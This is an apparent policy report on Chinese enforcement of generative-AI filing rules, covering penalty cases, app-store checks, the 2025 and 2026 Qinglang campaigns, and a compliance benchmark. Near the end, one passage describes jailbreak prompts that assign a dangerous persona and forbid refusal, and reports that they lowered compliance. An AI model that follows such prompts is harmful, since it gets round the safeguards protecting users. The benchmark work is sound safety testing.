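Doubao began external testing two days after the Interim Measures took effect and thirteen days before ByteDance received approval. KrASIA reports that people could log in with a phone number, a Douyin account or an Apple ID, and does not mention invitations. If anyone could sign up during the test, Doubao was already a public service before it was approved. But KrASIA wrote this after the approval and may have been describing the version that opened on 31 August. In either case, the CAC included ByteDance in the first group of companies it approved.

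KrASIA reports that MiniMax had already released Glow and Inspo when the CAC approved its language model, but does not give dates or say whether the approval covered either product. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, so any version of either product still open to the public after that date probably needed a filing.

Huawei and the other Chinese phone makers were selling phones with AI features long before the CAC began to identify phone-based services in its totals in the second half of 2026. They may have filed those features earlier as ordinary services, or used models that other companies had filed. If they did neither, the authorities tolerated from Chinese brands what they did not allow Apple to do. The totals do not show which of these happened, because they do not match each phone's features to a filing.

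The larger difficulty is that the six services in the table belong to some of the most closely watched companies in China. They make up less than half of one percent of the 1,245 services on the national list, and reporters covered most of their launches day by day. Their owners also have more to lose than most, because ByteDance and Alibaba run other businesses that depend on regulators' goodwill and Apple needs a ministry licence to sell its phones. A developer with one website connected to somebody else's model has far less at stake and can launch unnoticed.

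Some services launched without approval. In the first half of 2024, officials in Chongqing found small websites offering AI services without an assessment or filing, according to *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a commentary by the law firm 观韬. Operators of such services rarely announce a launch date that could be compared with the list of filed services, so most of the evidence about them comes from enforcement cases.

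## Action against unfiled services and checks after approval

The Interim Measures set no fine for offering an unfiled service. Under Article 21, regulators punish violations through other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticize the provider publicly or order it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

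The April 2023 draft would have let officials add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan when a provider refused to comply or the case was serious. The final text dropped the fine, along with strict time limits for retraining models that broke the rules. *Full steam ahead* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that regulators can still impose financial penalties under other legislation. The final text also gave the CAC the power to ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against services based abroad, which presumably means blocking them.

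Officials can therefore fine the operator of an unfiled service only for breaching some other law. In the cases below, regulators most often cite the Cybersecurity Law. An amended version took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm 植德's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026). Its new Article 20 expressly covers AI but does not make failure to file an offence. It only requires the state to support innovation and strengthen risk prevention and supervision. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* concludes that the article creates no detailed compliance duties, although it provides a statutory basis for later rules.

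Pi and colleagues describe heavier consequences for companies that do not file: blocked launches, forced removals, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. They do not count how often any of these happens.

### Penalty cases

Published decisions that name the operator of an unfiled service seem to be rare. The clearest is from the southwestern city of Chongqing, where the local CAC office named the Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio in mid-2024. Feng reported in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that the studio, which ran more than ten websites, had provided ChatGPT "without going through a safety assessment". Officials summoned its representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately.

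Chongqing penalized three providers for illegally offering generative AI services and a fourth for spreading illegal content, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024). The studio may be one of the first three. Other local authorities punished website operators for unauthorized access in the first half of 2024, Feng reported.

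The Rongcheng studio was reselling a foreign model that the authorities do not allow on the mainland, so it had no realistic way to comply by filing. Officials ordered it to cut off access rather than submit an application. The case shows that they will act against a tiny operator, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a small Chinese developer whose own chatbot lacked a filing number.

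Later cases had less to do with the duty to file. In September 2025 the CAC published ten "typical" enforcement cases, one of which involved a Zhejiang technology company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025). That case concerned the safety assessment required by the older rules on deep synthesis, which cover AI-generated and AI-altered media. In December 2025 officials in Chongqing's Rongchang district acted against an AI platform whose chat function had produced prohibited material. They ordered the operator to fix the problems by a deadline and formally warned the staff responsible, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). They relied on both the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures, but the breach was a lack of security and moderation systems.

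The sanctions whose details are known were orders or warnings, not fines. For a small operator, an order to shut off its only product may be worse than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

### App stores as gatekeepers

Officials can also have app stores remove an app without punishing its developer, so penalty counts alone understate enforcement. In November 2025, Shanghai's regulator told stores to take down 54 noncompliant apps and penalized three service sites that had refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025).

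App stores were removing generative AI apps before the filing duty existed. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it had removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to lawyers at Han Kun. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China, including one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

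Pi and colleagues found that some app stores now require an algorithm filing number before listing a new app. That number does not prove that the app's model has passed large-model filing. Huawei's check seems better targeted. In the first half of 2026, the company added a dedicated review of generative AI filing and content labelling to its app store, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which reproduces a CAC notice.

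In principle, a reviewer can make such a check by asking the developer for the model name and number that a live service must display, then comparing them with the published lists. It is easy to reject an app without a number, but harder to catch one that quotes a genuine number and calls a different model, because the reviewer would have to find out which model produces the answers.

App store checks have two advantages over penalties. They can apply to every new app, even if no one has complained about it, and they take few of the regulator's resources. But they do not cover websites, such as those the Rongcheng studio ran.

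### The 2025 and 2026 campaigns

The largest enforcement figures come from the Qinglang campaigns, which The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) calls an annual enforcement mechanism. The 2025 campaign on the misuse of AI began in late April. In Shanghai, its six targets included unregistered AI services, tools that digitally undress people, and the cloning of faces or voices without consent. By mid-June, the city's regulator had taken down about 2,700 AI agents, removed more than 820,000 posts and penalized more than 1,400 accounts, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

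The CAC gave filing higher priority in 2026. On 30 April it launched a four-month campaign to examine large models for "registration compliance", among other things, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The first phase dealt with what the CAC called problems at the source. Failure to complete large-model filing was the first target listed, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). The CAC's July notice again listed failure to file or register first.

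The second phase turned to harmful content. The figures in the table come from the July notice and the CAC's September notice, which Xinhua reproduced in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

| | Phase one, reported 6 July 2026 | Phase two, reported 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Missing filings and registrations, weak safety review, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
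| Products "dealt with" | More than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products | More than 2,400 websites, apps and similar services |
| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.6 million |
| Accounts penalized | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Cases about filing | Not stated | Not stated |

Neither total shows how many products lacked a filing or registration, and the number could be small. The 14,000 products include agents, which are often customized chatbots that people build on a larger company's platform. Shanghai alone removed about 2,700 agents in under two months in 2025, so agents could easily make up much of the national figure. The CAC says products were "dealt with" but does not say how many it closed and how many it allowed to continue after changes.

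In the July notice, the CAC described the work of five provincial-level offices and five companies. Only the entry on Huawei's app store mentions filing, so the examples do not suggest that filing took up most of the effort. Beijing's office removed a batch of AI apps for unspecified violations. Jiangsu's office opened a channel for complaints about data poisoning, missing labels and other abuses.

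In September the CAC described seven kinds of case, none of which concerned filing. Six involved accounts that posted content such as fake disaster scenes, altered versions of classic novels and videos imitating public figures. The seventh involved AI products, including several whose agents contained sexual material. Operators that refused to correct such problems faced warnings, fines, removal or closure. An unfiled chatbot with harmless answers would probably have attracted little attention in this phase.

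The two phases had different targets, and the second total does not expressly include agents, so the drop from 14,000 products to 2,400 does not by itself show that officials had relaxed enforcement. Shanghai's 2025 figures cover only one city and do not show whether the national effort grew in 2026.

### Supervision after filing

Companies remain under supervision once they have a filing number. Bit Wise found that the CAC appeared to stay in contact with providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. The 2026 notices give some examples. Zhejiang's office had companies improve how their models judge meaning and run frequent regression tests, which check whether an update has brought back old faults. It later held individual compliance consultations with major platforms. The CAC also credited Zhipu AI with building a system to catch users who disguise a harmful request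 over several turns of conversation, and DeepSeek with screening its training data for anomalies. These are official success stories, and the notices include no test results.

There is less public evidence of companies carrying out their formal duty to report changes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) recorded only one changed entry for September and October 2026, which is very few for a list of that size. Chinese developers update their models far more often. Most updates may not count as reportable changes, or the CAC may handle them without publishing them. Companies may also not be reporting them, in which case the model that officials tested could differ considerably from the one people now use.

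The authorities also punish large companies that already have approved models. On 28 April 2026, two days before the campaign began, the CAC announced action against three products from ByteDance, which had received early approval in 2023. The apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI had failed to label AI-generated content properly. Officials summoned the platforms, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the people responsible, according to Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). The announcement did not give details of the penalties. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reported that the CAC cited the Interim Measures among the rules broken.

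Independent tests can also check models after filing. Cui, Fang and colleagues (*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, 2026) tested 20 models, eleven of them from outside China, on 2,303 questions in Chinese. They took 2,100 questions from an existing safety test by Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute, and wrote 203 more about China's constitution. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the rules and whether the tested model had refused to respond. Legal experts corrected a sample of the cases where these three models disagreed, and the corrections informed their later judgments. On 249 questions held back for checking, the system's judgments matched those of the majority of three experts 98.8% of the time.

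Chinese models complied more often in all six categories of question. The gap was widest on the constitution and "socialist core values" and narrower on commercial matters. But five of the eleven foreign models also met the study's compliance threshold. The researchers published exact rates for ten models:

| Chinese model | Compliance | Foreign model | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | Claude 4.5 | 98.3% |
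| Kimi K2 | 96.8% | GPT-5.1 | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6% | Gemma 2 27B | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 86.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% |
| Yi 34B | 73.2% | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% |

The gap between the Chinese and foreign models widened when the researchers rewrote questions as jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They gave the model a dangerous persona and told it not to refuse. Average compliance fell from 97% to 91% among the Chinese models tested and from 89% to 61% among the foreign ones.

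These results fit a system that pushes companies to control political content, but they do not show that filing caused the difference. Claude had the highest rate in the table without going through Chinese filing. The researchers tested models rather than finished services, which may have extra filters, and did not compare filed Chinese services with unfiled ones. Two Chinese models fell below 90%, the pass mark in the national standard, but this does not show that officials approved substandard services. Yi 34B came out before China published its detailed safety requirements in February 2024, and DeepSeek 7B is much smaller than the models behind DeepSeek's public chatbot.

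### Whether enforcement is lax and reactive

In *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) compared regulation in China, the EU and the United States. They argued that China's rules are perhaps the most onerous on paper but that enforcement is "relatively lax". In their account, the state expects large companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to comply fully, but informally gives smaller firms leeway because it wants them to innovate. Start-ups escape attention as long as they have no large public presence. The central authorities step in when something threatens stability, sometimes with severe penalties. They cite the crackdown on Alibaba and its financial affiliate Ant Group between 2020 and 2022 as an example.

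The paper bases this conclusion on earlier scholarship and other industries, and does not examine penalties under the Interim Measures. Its claim about small firms was already too strong in 2024, when authorities in Chongqing acted against a little-known studio. Campaigns since then have reached thousands of products, many of which must have had small audiences. The first phase of the 2026 campaign is also hard to describe as purely reactive, because the CAC put missing filings ahead of harmful content. A missing filing is a procedural fault that officials can pursue before a service has caused any harm.

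Other parts of the argument have better support. The known sanctions are mild, and nearly all the detailed cases involve content that had already appeared or a foreign model the authorities wanted to keep out. The CAC has not published a figure for unfiled services, although it counts deleted posts and penalized accounts. The published record would look much the same if the CAC were treating small developers leniently whenever their products caused no trouble.

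The timing suggests that enforcement comes in bursts on top of a lower level of routine work. Both campaigns began in late April. Cases continued after the first months of the 2025 campaign, in September, November and December, but most concerned content, security or unspecified violations. Filing was the CAC's first priority for only about two months, from the end of April to early July 2026. The Legal 500 nevertheless describes a shift from writing rules to active supervision, and notes that the CAC opened a platform for complaints about AI in June 2026. That platform and the app-store checks could make enforcement steadier if they continue between campaigns. The rise in local registrations in September and October, after the four-month campaign was due to end, may partly reflect such pressure.
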